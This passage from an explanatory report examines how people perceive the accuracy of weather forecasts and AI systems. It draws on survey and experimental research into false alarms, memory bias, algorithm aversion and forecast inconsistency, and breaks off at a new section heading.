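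Near misses also cause disagreement. A warning is officially a false alarm if the tornado touches down just outside the warned area or a few minutes after the warning expires, or if nobody can confirm the tornado. But people who watched the funnel pass a mile outside the area would probably say the warning was right. Conversely, a warning is officially a success if a tornado hits a barn at one end of the warned area, even if thousands of people at the other end see only rain. Lim and colleagues cite research in the southern United States that found residents regarded a warning or siren as a false alarm if there was no clear sign of a tornado.

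Trainor and colleagues asked their respondents to describe a false alarm in their own words and sorted the answers into six groups.

| What respondents said a false alarm is | Share |
|---|---|
| A justified alert for an event that did not happen as predicted | 41.1% |
| An alert without good cause, including mistakes and lies | 35.2% |
| Did not know | 8.5% |
| A test or malfunction of the warning system | 6.8% |
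| Nothing happened, with no further explanation | 6.1% |
| There is no such thing | 2.3% |

Only the first group understands "false alarm" in roughly the official sense. More than a third of respondents consider a false alarm somebody's fault, and a few of them said that forecasters lie. When these respondents say that false alarms are rare, they may mean only that forecasters seldom issue warnings for no reason, which is true. This probably explains part of the difference between the low ratings and the high official false alarm ratio.

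Lindsey Barnes and colleagues proposed in 2007 rating warnings on a scale of accuracy that includes close calls, instead of dividing them into hits and false alarms. Trainor and colleagues think their own results support this, because many people distinguished real mistakes from reasonable warnings of events that didn't happen.

If people generally counted near misses as errors, they would think forecasts less accurate than the record shows. For tornado warnings, the surveys found the opposite. Similarly, a large majority of app users did not consider a rain forecast inaccurate if it stayed dry where they were but rained nearby. This weakens the idea that people think badly of forecasts because correctly predicted showers missed them, although that will still be true of some people.

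### Limits of the surveys

Who answers a survey affects the result. Trainor and colleagues had a response rate of 11%, and 31% of their respondents were over 65, compared with 13% of the people in the counties they studied. They accepted a low rate so that they could interview people while their memories were fresh. Most respondents had also just had a real tornado in their county, often after a warning, which gave them good reason to think well of warnings. But timing cannot fully explain the low estimates of false alarms, because Lim and colleagues also found low estimates and did not time their surveys to follow a storm.

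People's accounts of their own behaviour are less dependable than their opinions. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, 58% agreed that after a false alarm they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 44% agreed they would be more critical of them. Some respondents may have said they would follow directions because that was the responsible answer. Answers about feelings may be more candid. People reported more relief and gratitude when a warning turned out to be a false alarm, and no more anger than during the warning itself.

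None of these surveys can show why a person rates forecasts as they do. Two people in the same town with the same forecasts may give ratings of 60% and 90%. One may remember a ruined wedding, while the other has had a run of good weekends or likes the local presenter. The surveys did not record which forecasts people had seen or which they remembered, so researchers cannot tell whether one memorable miss lowered somebody's rating.

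## How memory and attention could distort a judgment of accuracy

Weather forecasters explain the jokes about them by saying that people forget the correct forecasts and remember the wrong ones. *How far out can we forecast the weather*, a page from University of Georgia Extension, states this as fact. Veronica Johnson, a television meteorologist in Washington, said much the same in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Forecasts not always right, but people check them anyway* (2005): "When you're wrong, that's when they remember." Neither offers evidence for it.

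In the AP-Ipsos poll the newspaper reported, four in ten people said that in the past month they had made plans based on a forecast that turned out to be wrong. Even a very good forecaster could produce that result. If each person makes ten plans a month that depend on the weather, and the forecast is right 95% of the time, the chance that all ten plans work out is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The other 40% of people will have at least one spoiled plan.

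Those people have also had eight or nine plans that went well. Whether they judge the forecaster's accuracy fairly depends on how many of those plans they remember.

### A simple model of recall

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. Most people think that more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter, because it is easier to search memory for words by their first letter. A typical text actually contains about twice as many words with K as the third letter.

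A short calculation shows what this could do to a judgment of accuracy. Suppose a source gives N forecasts or answers, and a share p of them are wrong. Someone later recalls each correct one with probability r and each wrong one with probability w × r, so that w measures how much more memorable errors are. This person will recall about pN × wr errors and (1 − p)N × r correct answers. If they take the share of errors among the cases they recall as the source's error rate, N and r cancel out:

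perceived error rate = pw / (pw + 1 − p)

When errors and successes are equally memorable (w = 1), the perceived error rate equals the true one. If 10% of outputs are wrong and errors are four times as memorable, the perceived error rate is 0.4 / 1.3, or 31%. If 5% are wrong, the perceived rate is 17%.

So the model predicts that people will exaggerate the error rate but still notice improvement. When the true rate falls by five points, from 10% to 5%, the perceived rate falls by 13 points. Memorable errors alone can't explain distrust that persists as accuracy improves. For the perceived rate to stay at 31% while the true rate halves, w would have to rise from 4 to 8.4. Errors may well become more striking as they become rarer, but they would have to become more than twice as memorable each time the error rate halved.

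The Hong Kong surveys allow a rough check. In 2025 residents thought 77% of the Observatory's forecasts were accurate, while the Observatory's own score was 90%. If both used the same standard, w would be about 2.7. With the same w, the 73% that residents gave in the early 1990s would correspond to an official score of 88%. That would mean the official score rose only two points in three decades, which is implausibly little, so either residents' standards rose or errors became more memorable. We can't tell which from the surveys.

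In the model, people also notice every error. That is nearly true for rain, but a wrong answer from an AI system may look exactly like a right one. For *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), researchers asked ChatGPT users to recall times it had given them wrong answers. Most said they could generally tell when an answer was wrong, especially on subjects they knew. One relied on whether the wording seemed odd, which is a weak test.

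People remember an unnoticed error as a success. If they notice only a share d of the errors, the formula becomes pdw / (pdw + 1 − pd). With 10% of answers wrong and errors four times as memorable, someone who notices a quarter of the errors will put the error rate at about 9%, which is nearly correct by luck. Someone who notices one in ten will put it at 4%. The same memory bias that makes people underrate weather forecasters could therefore leave them overrating a chatbot. Some of the ChatGPT users started with high expectations and grew cautious after noticing errors, which fits the model if they got better at spotting them.

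### What makes an error come to mind

Errors are probably more memorable than successes. Psychologists have found in many settings that bad events affect people more than good events of similar size, and a correct forecast usually gives people nothing to remember. The German visitors' harsher grades for unexpected bad weather also suggest that errors stand out more, though those visitors were reading about errors, not remembering them.

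How extreme an outcome is may matter more than whether it is bad. Madan, Ludvig and Spetch (2013), in *Remembering the best and worst of times*, had people choose repeatedly between fixed and risky options. They argue that people remember the largest gains and losses best and give both too much weight in later decisions. If so, people should remember a spectacular success, such as a hurricane forecast that identifies the right stretch of coast three days ahead, as well as they remember a spectacular failure, while ordinary successes and small errors fade.

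Carey Morewedge, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson found that people can recall an extreme case without realizing that it is extreme. Their paper, *The least likely of times* (2005), reports three studies. In one, according to Dean's *See How Easily You Can Avoid The Memory Bias*, they randomly assigned 62 subway passengers to describe any occasion when they had missed a train, the worst such occasion, or any three such occasions. The passengers rated how they had felt at the time, then predicted how they would feel if they missed their train that day.

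Passengers who could describe any occasion chose one as unpleasant as those described by passengers asked for their worst. But passengers who knew they had picked their worst occasion expected to be only moderately upset, while those who had picked it unknowingly expected to be very upset. Passengers who recalled three occasions remembered a milder mix of experiences and also made milder predictions.

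The pattern held for pleasant events too. *Overestimating the impact of future events* (Jarrett, 2005), a summary for the British Psychological Society, reports that sports fans asked to recall any win by their team chose one as enjoyable as the best win other fans could remember. In the third study, people who made a prediction without first recalling anything also made extreme predictions.

All of these people were predicting their own feelings, and the subway groups had only about 20 people each. If the finding carries over to judgments of accuracy, someone who rates a forecaster by thinking of an example will probably think of an unusual one and take it for typical. Researchers could easily test this by asking some people to recall any forecast and others to recall the worst one they can remember, then having everyone rate the forecaster's accuracy. Those asked for the worst forecast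 should give more moderate ratings, because they know their example is unusual.

Single cases also last longer in memory than figures do. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), by Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann, compared the two. According to a summary from RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, the 984 respondents in the main experiment made guesses about three products. They first saw a statistic summarizing many reviews for one product, a single review with some description for another, and nothing for the third. The researchers measured their beliefs immediately and a day later. Over that day, the effect of the statistics faded by 73% and the effect of the single reviews by 32%.

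If a statistic and a story each moved someone's belief by ten points, about three points of the statistic's effect and seven of the story's would remain the next day. A weather service's published accuracy would therefore lose its influence faster than a neighbour's anecdote, even if people believed both at first. This does not favour bad news in particular, since a story about a forecast that saved someone's boat should last as long as one about a forecast that failed.

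### Retelling

Which stories people remember also depends on which ones they retell. In *Memory Rehearsal and Belief Biases*, Conlon (2024) measured how retelling affects memory and beliefs. The survey asked participants to name nine classes they had taken in high school or college, either four that had gone well by their usual standard and five that had gone badly, or the reverse. The true share of successes was therefore 44% or 56%. Each participant then discussed three of the classes with a chatbot, for up to seven and a half minutes per class. A coin flip decided whether the three were all successes or all failures.

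A week later, participants estimated the chance that a class picked at random from their original nine was a success. They could win money for a good estimate. They also listed as many of the nine as they could remember. The final sample was 370 people.

Participants recalled 72.1% of the classes they had discussed and 45.9% of the others. Their beliefs shifted accordingly. People who had talked about successes thought 61.8% of their nine classes had gone well, compared with 45.3% for people who had talked about failures. All of them had written the full list themselves a week earlier.

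They could have corrected for this. Everyone knew which classes they had discussed, and anyone who has revised for an exam knows that going over something helps one remember it. Conlon describes the failure to correct with a formula, which is approximately:

belief = truth + (1 − λ) × γ × Cov(a, y)

When a person judges a forecaster, y is 1 for each wrong forecast and 0 for each right one, and a is how much attention the person has since given to that forecast. The covariance is positive if the person pays more attention to the wrong ones. γ is how strongly retelling affects recall, and λ is how fully the person allows for that effect, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The bias disappears if people retell hits and misses equally often, or if they correct fully for retelling one more than the other. Conlon's participants hardly corrected at all. The gap in their beliefs was 79% as large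 as the gap in what they recalled, a difference within sampling error.

Conlon told half the participants in advance that they would later be paid for remembering the share of successes. They made the same choices about what to discuss as the other half, and the conversations distorted their beliefs just as much.

The experiment gives less support to the idea that people dwell on failures. Before the coin flip, participants said which classes they would prefer to discuss. Among those without a warning, 44.6% chose successes and 10% chose failures, and many explained that they liked thinking about times when they had done well. But these were their own successes, and people can talk about a forecaster's mistake without embarrassment. Rain at a wedding also makes a better story than sunshine. It seems likely that people retell forecasters' misses more than their hits, but Conlon's data can't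 show whether they do.

The recall rates suggest how large the effect might be. People were 1.6 times as likely to recall a class they had discussed as one they had not (72.1 / 45.9). If people discussed every wrong forecast once and no correct ones, w would be about 1.6, and a 10% error rate would feel like 15%. That is well below the 31% that results when w is 4, though repeated retelling could push w higher.

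### Do people remember misses better than hits?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people remember wrong forecasts from a weather forecaster, or wrong answers from an AI system, better than right ones. The nearest evidence is about prophetic dreams, and it suggests that people remember correct predictions better.

In *Psychological factors in precognitive dream experiences*, Watt, Ashley and colleagues (2014) gave 85 people, mostly students, what appeared to be a student's diary. It described eight dreams that each seemed to predict something, along with later events that confirmed four of the predictions and contradicted the other four. In one pair, the student dreamed of a terrible failure and then asked out a man she liked. He refused in the version that confirmed the dream and said yes in the version that contradicted it. After five minutes of an unrelated word task,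 participants wrote down as many pairs of dreams and events as they could remember.

On average, participants remembered 2.09 of the dreamer's four confirmed predictions and 0.86 of her four failed ones. They were about 40% as likely to remember a failed prediction as a confirmed one, which makes the dreamer look more accurate than she was. People who did not believe in the paranormal showed the same pattern as believers, so the difference did not come from people remembering what suited their beliefs.

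Watt and colleagues took the diary from Madey and Gilovich (1993), *Effect of Temporal Focus on the Recall of Expectancy-Consistent and Expectancy-Inconsistent Information*, whose four experiments help to explain the result. A dream doesn't specify when its events will happen, so a good day after a dream of failure doesn't clearly contradict it, and only a match stands out. When Madey and Gilovich's participants knew when the relevant events were likely to happen, they remembered confirmed and failed predictions more evenly and spent more equal amounts of time reading about each.

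A weather forecast is for a specific date, so it resembles the condition in which memory was more balanced. That suggests w is close to 1, unless the consequences of an error make it more memorable. Vaguer predictions, such as a forecast of an active hurricane season or a claim that AI will soon transform an industry, are more like the dreams, and people may give them too much credit.

Sklenar, Levy and Leshikar, who study how people remember the outcomes of their own predictions, likewise describe the earlier evidence as limited and as suggesting that people better remember outcomes that matched the prediction. Their participants predicted other people's behaviour, which is quite different from judging a weather service.

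The table applies the recall formula with the two values of w from experiments and with the earlier value of 4, which is only an illustration.

| True error rate | Perceived, w = 0.4 (dream diary) | Perceived, w = 1.6 (each error discussed once) | Perceived, w = 4 (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 29% | 50% |
| 10% | 4% | 15% | 31% |
| 5% | 2% | 8% | 17% |
| 2% | 1% | 3% | 7.5% |

The experiments are a poor guide to the size of w in everyday life. Reading about a stranger's dreams is much less upsetting than losing a hay crop, and five minutes or a week is much shorter than the years people take to form a view of weather forecasters. The experiments do show that w could be above or below 1. It may be below 1 for tornado false alarms, since people seem to barely register them.

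### Misremembered forecasts

People can't judge whether a forecast was right unless they remember it, and many don't. Wagenaar, Schreuder and van der Heijden (1985), in *Do TV pictures help people to remember the weather forecast?*, found in three experiments that people recalled only 22 to 29% of a forecast they had heard on the radio. Showing the newsreader or a map did not help. Animated symbols or written summaries helped slightly, but recall never rose above 34%.

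People who can't remember a prediction may reconstruct it from what happened, which is part of what psychologists call hindsight bias. For example, people who learn that a Gurkha army defeated the British are more likely to think they had predicted it. Meyvis, Ratner and Levav (2010) showed in *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?* that people also reconstruct their predictions of their own feelings in this way, which stops them from learning from their mistakes.

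Three of the five studies compared people's predictions, their later memories of those predictions, and the outcomes. In the Super Bowl study, students predicted how happy they would be five days after the game if their team lost. In the election study, John McCain's supporters predicted how happy they would be with the result a week after a victory for Barack Obama. In the third study, students predicted how much the flavour of one jellybean would change their enjoyment of the next. The last column below shows how much of the original error disappeared when people misremembered their prediction.

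| Study | People | Prediction | Prediction as remembered | Outcome | Share of error hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Bowl loss, 2005 (scale 1 to 7) | 19 | 3.95 | 4.47 | 4.89 | 55% |
| Election loss, 2008 (scale 1 to 9) | 73 | 1.89 | 2.44 | 2.73 | 65% |
| Jellybeans (difference between two ratings) | 30 | 29.8 | 12.4 | 10.3 | 89% |

People overestimated the effect each time, then remembered predicting a milder one. A fourth study suggests that their feelings at the time of recall partly caused this memory error. Students who listened to a sombre piece by Mahler recalled expecting less happiness from Obama's nomination than students who listened to Mozart did (5.54 against 6.75 on a nine-point scale).

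Meyvis and colleagues then tested whether these false memories prevented learning. After the jellybean tasting, they put 22 students' original predictions on top of the next set of papers, saying only that the sheet was there to keep the materials together. All the students then made a similar prediction about ice cream. Those who had seen their old predictions lowered their expected effect by 31.8 points, compared with 11.9 points for the 31 who had not.

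If people misremember a weather service's forecasts in the same way, they will overestimate its accuracy. For example, a family caught in a shower may wrongly remember hearing that showers were forecast. This effect would counteract any tendency to remember misses, and it would be strongest for forecasts that people only half heard. This is an extrapolation, because Meyvis and colleagues studied only people's predictions about themselves, and people may be less inclined to misremember in somebody else's favour. Still, their result suggests that showing people the old forecast next to what happened should make their estimates of the service's accuracy more accurate, though it could also lower them.

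### Why distrust might not fall as errors do

In the recall model, people notice improvement, so distrust that stays constant needs another explanation. Old impressions may linger. Suppose a source's error rate is 20% in the first year, 10% in the second and 5% in the third. Someone who gives each year equal weight will think that about 12% of its outputs are wrong, more than twice the current rate. If errors are also four times as memorable, that estimate will rise to 35%, while a newcomer who has known the source only in its third year will estimate 17%.

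The impression still falls, from 20% to 15% to 12%, but more slowly than the true rate. If accuracy then stops improving, the impression will slowly catch up, though after ten years it will still be 7%. If accuracy keeps improving, the impression will stay behind. This predicts that new users should rate a source more highly than people who have used it for years, even if both groups use the same version today.

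People have had more time to retell older events, so retelling could strengthen the effect of old impressions or reverse it. Conlon works out that for someone who likes to revisit happy memories, the distant past comes to look better and better, so the present seems like a decline. By the same reasoning, someone who keeps retelling a forecaster's old mistakes will think forecasts used to be terrible and have since improved. That could help explain why most people in Hong Kong kept saying forecasts had improved while their ratings of accuracy hardly changed, although nobody has tested this.

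Another explanation is that people use an accurate source more often, and so see more of its errors. Someone who asks an AI system one question a week and gets a right answer 90% of the time will see about five wrong answers a year. Someone who asks 20 questions a day and gets a right answer 98% of the time will see 146, about 28 times as many, even though the error rate is four-fifths lower.

The same goes for weather forecasts. Americans in the 2006 survey got about 115 forecasts a month, or 1,380 a year. Even if 95% of those were right, 69 a year would be wrong, more than enough for people to joke about.

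This matters only if people judge by the number of errors they remember and don't allow for the number of successes. The tornado surveys offer some sign of that, since people did not seem to be thinking about proportions. If people judge by counts, heavy users should be more critical than light users of the same source. Surveys may not show this, because people who think a source is accurate are also likely to use it more. An experiment could separate the two effects by randomly assigning people to heavy or light use.

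People may also stop using a source after a bad error, even if it is more accurate than the alternatives. Researchers call this algorithm aversion when the source is an algorithm. People who stop never see the later successes that would have changed their minds.

### When doubt is reasonable

Someone with a perfect memory can still doubt an accurate source if they have seen too little of it. A standard way to describe a rational learner is to start from a prior belief and update it with each success or failure. Suppose a farmer new to the area guesses that the local forecast is right 70% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from ten earlier forecasts, seven right and three wrong. After n more forecasts the farmer's estimate should be:

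estimate = (7 + number right) / (10 + n)

If the forecast is right 90% of the time, the farmer will typically see nine right forecasts among the first ten, and should then estimate its accuracy at 16/20, or 80%. The estimate should rise to 34/40, or 85%, after 30 forecasts and to 88% after 100. So even an unbiased farmer who makes no mistakes should ignore this very good forecast for the first 30 tries if they will cut hay only on forecasts that are right at least 85% of the time.

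Bad luck at the start makes it worse. About a quarter of people who try a source that is right 90% of the time will see at least two errors in the first ten tries. After exactly two errors, the farmer's estimate should be 75%. A source that is right 70% of the time is slightly more likely to get eight out of ten right than one that is right 90% of the time, so even a careful observer could not yet tell which kind of source it was.

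Pope, Buontempo and Economou (2017), in *Quantifying how user-interaction can modify the perception of the value*, applied this kind of reasoning to climate services, which provide forecasts and projections for planning in areas such as farming and energy. They modelled how much a forecast is worth to a user who starts with some belief about its accuracy, and concluded that such a user may need 30 or more forecasts to learn the service's real value. The match with the farmer's 30 is a coincidence, since the farmer would need 60 if the initial belief were twice as firm, and Pope and colleagues' estimate is for generic users.

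The time it takes to see 30 forecasts varies widely. Someone who checks tomorrow's weather every morning will see 30 in a month. Tornado warnings came about two and a half times a year in the average county that Lim and colleagues studied, so seeing 30 would take about 12 years. Seeing 30 seasonal climate forecasts would take 30 years or more, according to a conference abstract by Pope, Buontempo and colleagues (2017). A person who uses a chatbot heavily may get 30 answers in two days, but learns from them only by checking whether they are right.

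Pope and colleagues suggest that services can shorten the wait by working with users and showing them honestly how accurate the forecasts have been. In the farmer's formula, a verified record of 200 forecasts, 180 of them right, would count as much as having seen them and would raise the estimate to 89% on the first day. But the farmer would have to trust and remember the record, and the experiments on stories and statistics suggest that most of the effect of such a figure could be gone by the next day.

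The formula also assumes that the source's accuracy is fixed. Counting every past forecast equally is right in that case, but it produces the lag when accuracy is improving. A rational learner who knows that a weather service has changed its model, or that a new AI system has replaced an old one, should give less weight to experience with the old version. This leaves them less evidence about the new one, so they will reasonably be uncertain again for a while.

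Doubt that comes from limited experience should shrink as people see more forecasts, but in the recall model the exaggeration remains however many they have seen. Limited experience therefore can't explain the gap between residents' ratings and the official score in Hong Kong, where many people have had decades of daily forecasts from the same Observatory.

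## Experiments in which people watch a forecaster or an AI make mistakes

In an experiment, researchers can choose which errors to show, show them to some people and not to others, and compare how much each group then trusts or uses the forecaster or AI. Surveys don't record which errors people have seen.

### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people chose between a statistical model and a human forecaster. In three of them, participants in a laboratory at the Wharton School played an admissions officer and predicted how well real MBA students had done, as a percentile of their class, from eight facts such as test scores and work experience. In the other two, online workers predicted how US states ranked, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers. The model was a formula fitted to the same kinds of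 facts.

In four of the experiments, the researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts (10 in the airline task) beside the true results. Another made forecasts and saw how accurate their own were, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's or the human's forecasts would determine their bonus. In most experiments the human was the participant, but in one it was another person who had done the task earlier. The admissions task paid $1 for each of ten forecasts within five percentiles of the truth. The airline task paid $1 for one perfect forecast, less 15 cents for each rank of error.

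The model forecast more accurately than people in every experiment. Human forecasters' errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and 90 to 97% larger in the airline task. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not.

The table uses the researchers' test statistics to estimate how much less likely people were to choose the model if they had seen both forecasters perform than if they had not seen the model perform. Each figure is the largest gap in the share choosing the model that is consistent with those statistics, so the true gaps are probably a little smaller. If people split 70 to 30 between the options instead of evenly, for example, each gap shrinks by about a tenth.

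| Task and human alternative | People compared | Gap, everyone who saw both (points) | Gap, only those who saw the model do better (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, oneself | 271 | 41 | 33 |
| Admissions, another participant | 264 | 24 | 17 |
| Airline, oneself | 309 | 13 | 10 |
| Airline, oneself (larger repeat) | 783 | 16 | 12 |

The effect is smaller among people who watched the model do better than the human, and in the smaller airline experiment it could be due to chance (p = 0.11). People who had not seen the model do better had a good reason to prefer the human. In the first admissions experiment, 29 of the 90 people who saw both forecasters had beaten the model over the 15 practice forecasts.

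Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. In the first admissions experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only its forecasts. Confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistakes.

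That may be partly because the human forecaster was usually the participant. When it was another participant, seeing that person's forecasts lowered confidence in them by 0.32 points, not much less than the 0.44-point drop in confidence in the model after seeing its forecasts.

It was reasonable for participants to lose confidence in the admissions model. The researchers had described it as sophisticated, and participants then saw it miss by 23 percentiles on average. If the students' true percentiles were evenly spread, someone who answered "50" every time would miss by 25 on average. By the skill formula used for hurricanes, the model's skill was about 8% and the participants', with an average miss of about 27, was about −7%. In the airline task, always guessing the middle rank would miss by 12.5 ranks on average, so the model's skill was about 66% and the participants' about 33%. Seeing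 errors put people off the good model much less than the poor one, although the two tasks also differed in their participants and payments.

Betting on a human was less reasonable, because the human forecasts were even worse than the model's. In the first admissions experiment, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 with the model's ten official forecasts and $1.38 with their own. People in the control group were more confident in the model than in themselves. People who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in both, and most people with equal confidence chose the human.

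Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti proposed in 2020 that people might prefer a worse forecaster because they become less sensitive to additional error as errors grow. They found this diminishing sensitivity in nine studies with 4,820 participants. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that misses by five points matters more to people than the difference between missing by 20 and missing by 25.

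Dietvorst and Bharti found that people favour the more variable of two forecasters, other things being equal, and are less willing to use even the best possible algorithm in fields where nobody can predict well. For example, if a model always misses by 20, while a human misses by 5 half the time and by 40 the other half, the human's average error is larger, at 22.5. But if a person's displeasure grows with the square root of the error, their average displeasure is 4.5 with the model and 4.3 with the human, so they prefer the human. This person could know exactly how accurate both forecasters are and still choose the less accurate one.

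The idea fits the larger aversion in the admissions task, where outcomes are much harder to predict than airline traffic. But the model also gave more near-perfect answers in that task. About 18% of its official forecasts fell within five percentiles of the truth, compared with 14% of the participants' own. People who rejected the model because they wanted the best chance of a near-perfect answer must have misjudged which forecasts were more likely to provide one.

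Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

### Algorithm appreciation

People who have not seen an algorithm make mistakes often prefer its advice to a person's. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, had participants make an estimate, gave them advice, and let them revise the estimate. They measured how far people moved:

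weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, is advised 163 and settles on 151 has moved 8 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, giving it a weight of 40%. Within each experiment, everyone received the same advice, and only its label differed.

| Task | Participants | Weight if labelled an algorithm's | Weight if labelled people's |
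|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 45% | 30% |
| Predicting songs' places in the US chart | 215 | 37% | 21% |
| Predicting how much someone would like a date | 286 | 38% | 26% |
| Guessing the weight again, with advice from one other participant | 102 | 50% | 35% |

The preference in the last row is easy to justify, because one stranger's guess is weak evidence. In the other rows, the human advice was the average of dozens or hundreds of people's estimates. The advice about the photograph was 163 pounds and the true weight was 164, so people who moved further toward the advice became more accurate. Even when the advice was labeled as an algorithm's, people on average moved less than halfway toward it, which is too little for advice that accurate.

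Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the dating result. The researchers expected people to give human advice 14 points more weight, but people gave it 11 points less. The researchers may have misread *Algorithm Aversion* as showing that people generally distrust algorithms. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in its control groups, who had seen no errors, chose the model more often than the human. The two sets of experiments therefore agree when participants have seen no errors.

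Apart from the errors, the experiments differed in whose judgment the algorithm was compared with. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline choice with 403 new participants, none of whom saw past performance. Participants preferred the algorithm less strongly when the alternative was their own estimate than when it was another person's. In a further experiment, national security professionals who regularly make forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

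How much people appear to trust an algorithm also depends on how reliance is measured. In the Wharton experiments, people had to rely entirely on one forecaster. Under that rule, someone who thinks an algorithm is almost as good as they are picks themselves and seems averse to algorithms. When allowed to blend the two forecasts, the same person, with the same belief, moves nearly halfway toward the algorithm and seems to appreciate it.

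People do not always reject advice from a source they have seen make mistakes. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people kept agreeing with a computer adviser after seeing its errors.

Later work suggests that the task matters as well. A 2025 meta-analysis of 163 studies by Xin Qin and colleagues found that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, and preferred humans otherwise. Guessing a weight from a photograph comes closer to meeting the conditions for preferring AI than judging an applicant does. *In Praise of Computation* found that people choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings split about evenly. After learning something about the algorithm, many moved toward it, and many others did not change their minds.

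People who make forecasts over a long period may give algorithms even less weight. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) studied an eight-month tournament in which people predicted political and economic outcomes, such as the exchange rate of the South Korean won. Some of them could see a machine forecast. The paper compared their answers with those of people who could not, and estimated that forecasters gave the machine an average weight of 14%, compared with 37 to 50% in Logg and colleagues' experiments. Only the best forecasters relied on the machine when it was likely to do well.

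Telling people how accurate an AI is can also change whether they follow it. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written statements were lies, with the help of a fictitious AI lie detector. People followed it more when told it was 89% accurate than when told it was 54% accurate. However, the more confident its verdicts were, the further people departed from them, especially when it judged a statement to be a lie. Loconte and colleagues attribute this partly to people overestimating their own ability to spot lies, which for laypeople is close to chance. They also suggest that people hesitate to accuse somebody of lying, which, like overconfidence, can happen without the AI having made any mistakes.

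### Forecasts that change from day to day

People can lose trust in a forecast when it changes, even before anyone knows whether it was right. Forecasters worry about this and sometimes keep an old forecast to avoid seeming erratic. In October 2016, forecasters warned that historic winds would hit western Washington State on a Saturday. The risk was falling by late Friday, but they did not immediately downgrade the warning, and the extreme winds never came. Critics called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

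Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, tested whether forecasters keep more of users' trust by sticking to an earlier forecast than by changing it. Students at the University of Washington advised schools whether to close on a Wednesday, using snow forecasts issued on Monday and Tuesday. They were told to advise closing if they expected at least six inches. They lost 2 points for closing a school and 6 points for leaving one open on a day with six inches or more. They received $1 for every 4 points they had left above 72.

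Tuesday's forecast was exactly right in half the main trials and two inches off in the other half. Half the forecasts changed from Monday to Tuesday. After learning how much snow fell, students rated their trust in the forecasts on a six-point scale.

| Experiment | Unchanged and right | Changed and right | Unchanged and wrong | Changed and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (363 students) | 3.45 | 3.25 | 2.96 | 2.90 |
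| 2 (162 students) | 3.54 | 3.29 | 3.10 | 2.96 |
| 3 (158 students) | 3.70 | 3.21 | 3.11 | 2.89 |

An error lowered trust by about 0.4 points in every experiment, while a change lowered it by 0.14, 0.20 and 0.35 points. The standardized effects (Cohen's d) were 0.69 to 0.79 for errors and 0.24 to 0.61 for changes.

The third experiment is the fairest comparison because it is the only one in which every change and every error was the same size and crossed the six-inch line that decided the right advice. To arrange this, Burgeno and Joslyn had to make Monday's forecast match the actual snowfall whenever the forecast changed and Tuesday's was wrong, so students may have given such forecasts partial credit.

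When people penalize a forecaster for changing a forecast, they may partly be penalizing an error. If Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts for the same event differ and Tuesday's is right, Monday's must have been wrong.

A forecaster who learns on Tuesday that Monday's forecast is probably wrong can either correct it or stay consistent. In three comparisons, students trusted snow forecasts that changed and were right more than forecasts that stayed the same and were wrong, by 0.29, 0.19 and 0.10 points, though the last difference could be chance. Forecasters who kept an outdated forecast therefore gained no trust once the snow had fallen, and they usually lost some.

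An extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised students' own estimates by about 0.8 inches, while an extra inch in Monday's raised them by about 0.1, so they treated the newer forecast as a replacement for the older one. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was four inches, they advised closing 23% of the time if the forecast had changed and 9% if it had not. They seem to have taken a change as a sign of uncertainty and acted more cautiously.

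The forecasts in these experiments were artificial. Only half were accurate, and every change was small. *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust and Decision-Making* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023) therefore used 130 real forecasts and outcomes from a snowstorm in the eastern United States in February 2017, with a few alterations. The 398 students did the same kind of task, again with a cash bonus.

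In this experiment, changes to the snow forecast slightly increased students' trust. Each inch of change raised the odds of a higher trust rating by about 8%, while each inch of error raised the odds of a lower rating by about 15%. The researchers had predicted, and registered in advance, that changes would reduce trust. They suggest that the changes alerted students to uncertainty. Errors reduced trust less among the half of students who also saw the probability of heavy snow.

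Errors reduced trust in all four experiments, while changes to a forecast had a smaller effect, sometimes raising trust and sometimes lowering it. The National Hurricane Center accepts some loss of accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. If people respond to hurricane forecasts as they do to snow forecasts, this practice probably does little to increase trust in the center. It may have other benefits, since changing advice, such as an evacuation order, could be more harmful than changing a number, but Burgeno and Joslyn did not test advice.

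### Errors on easy and hard tasks

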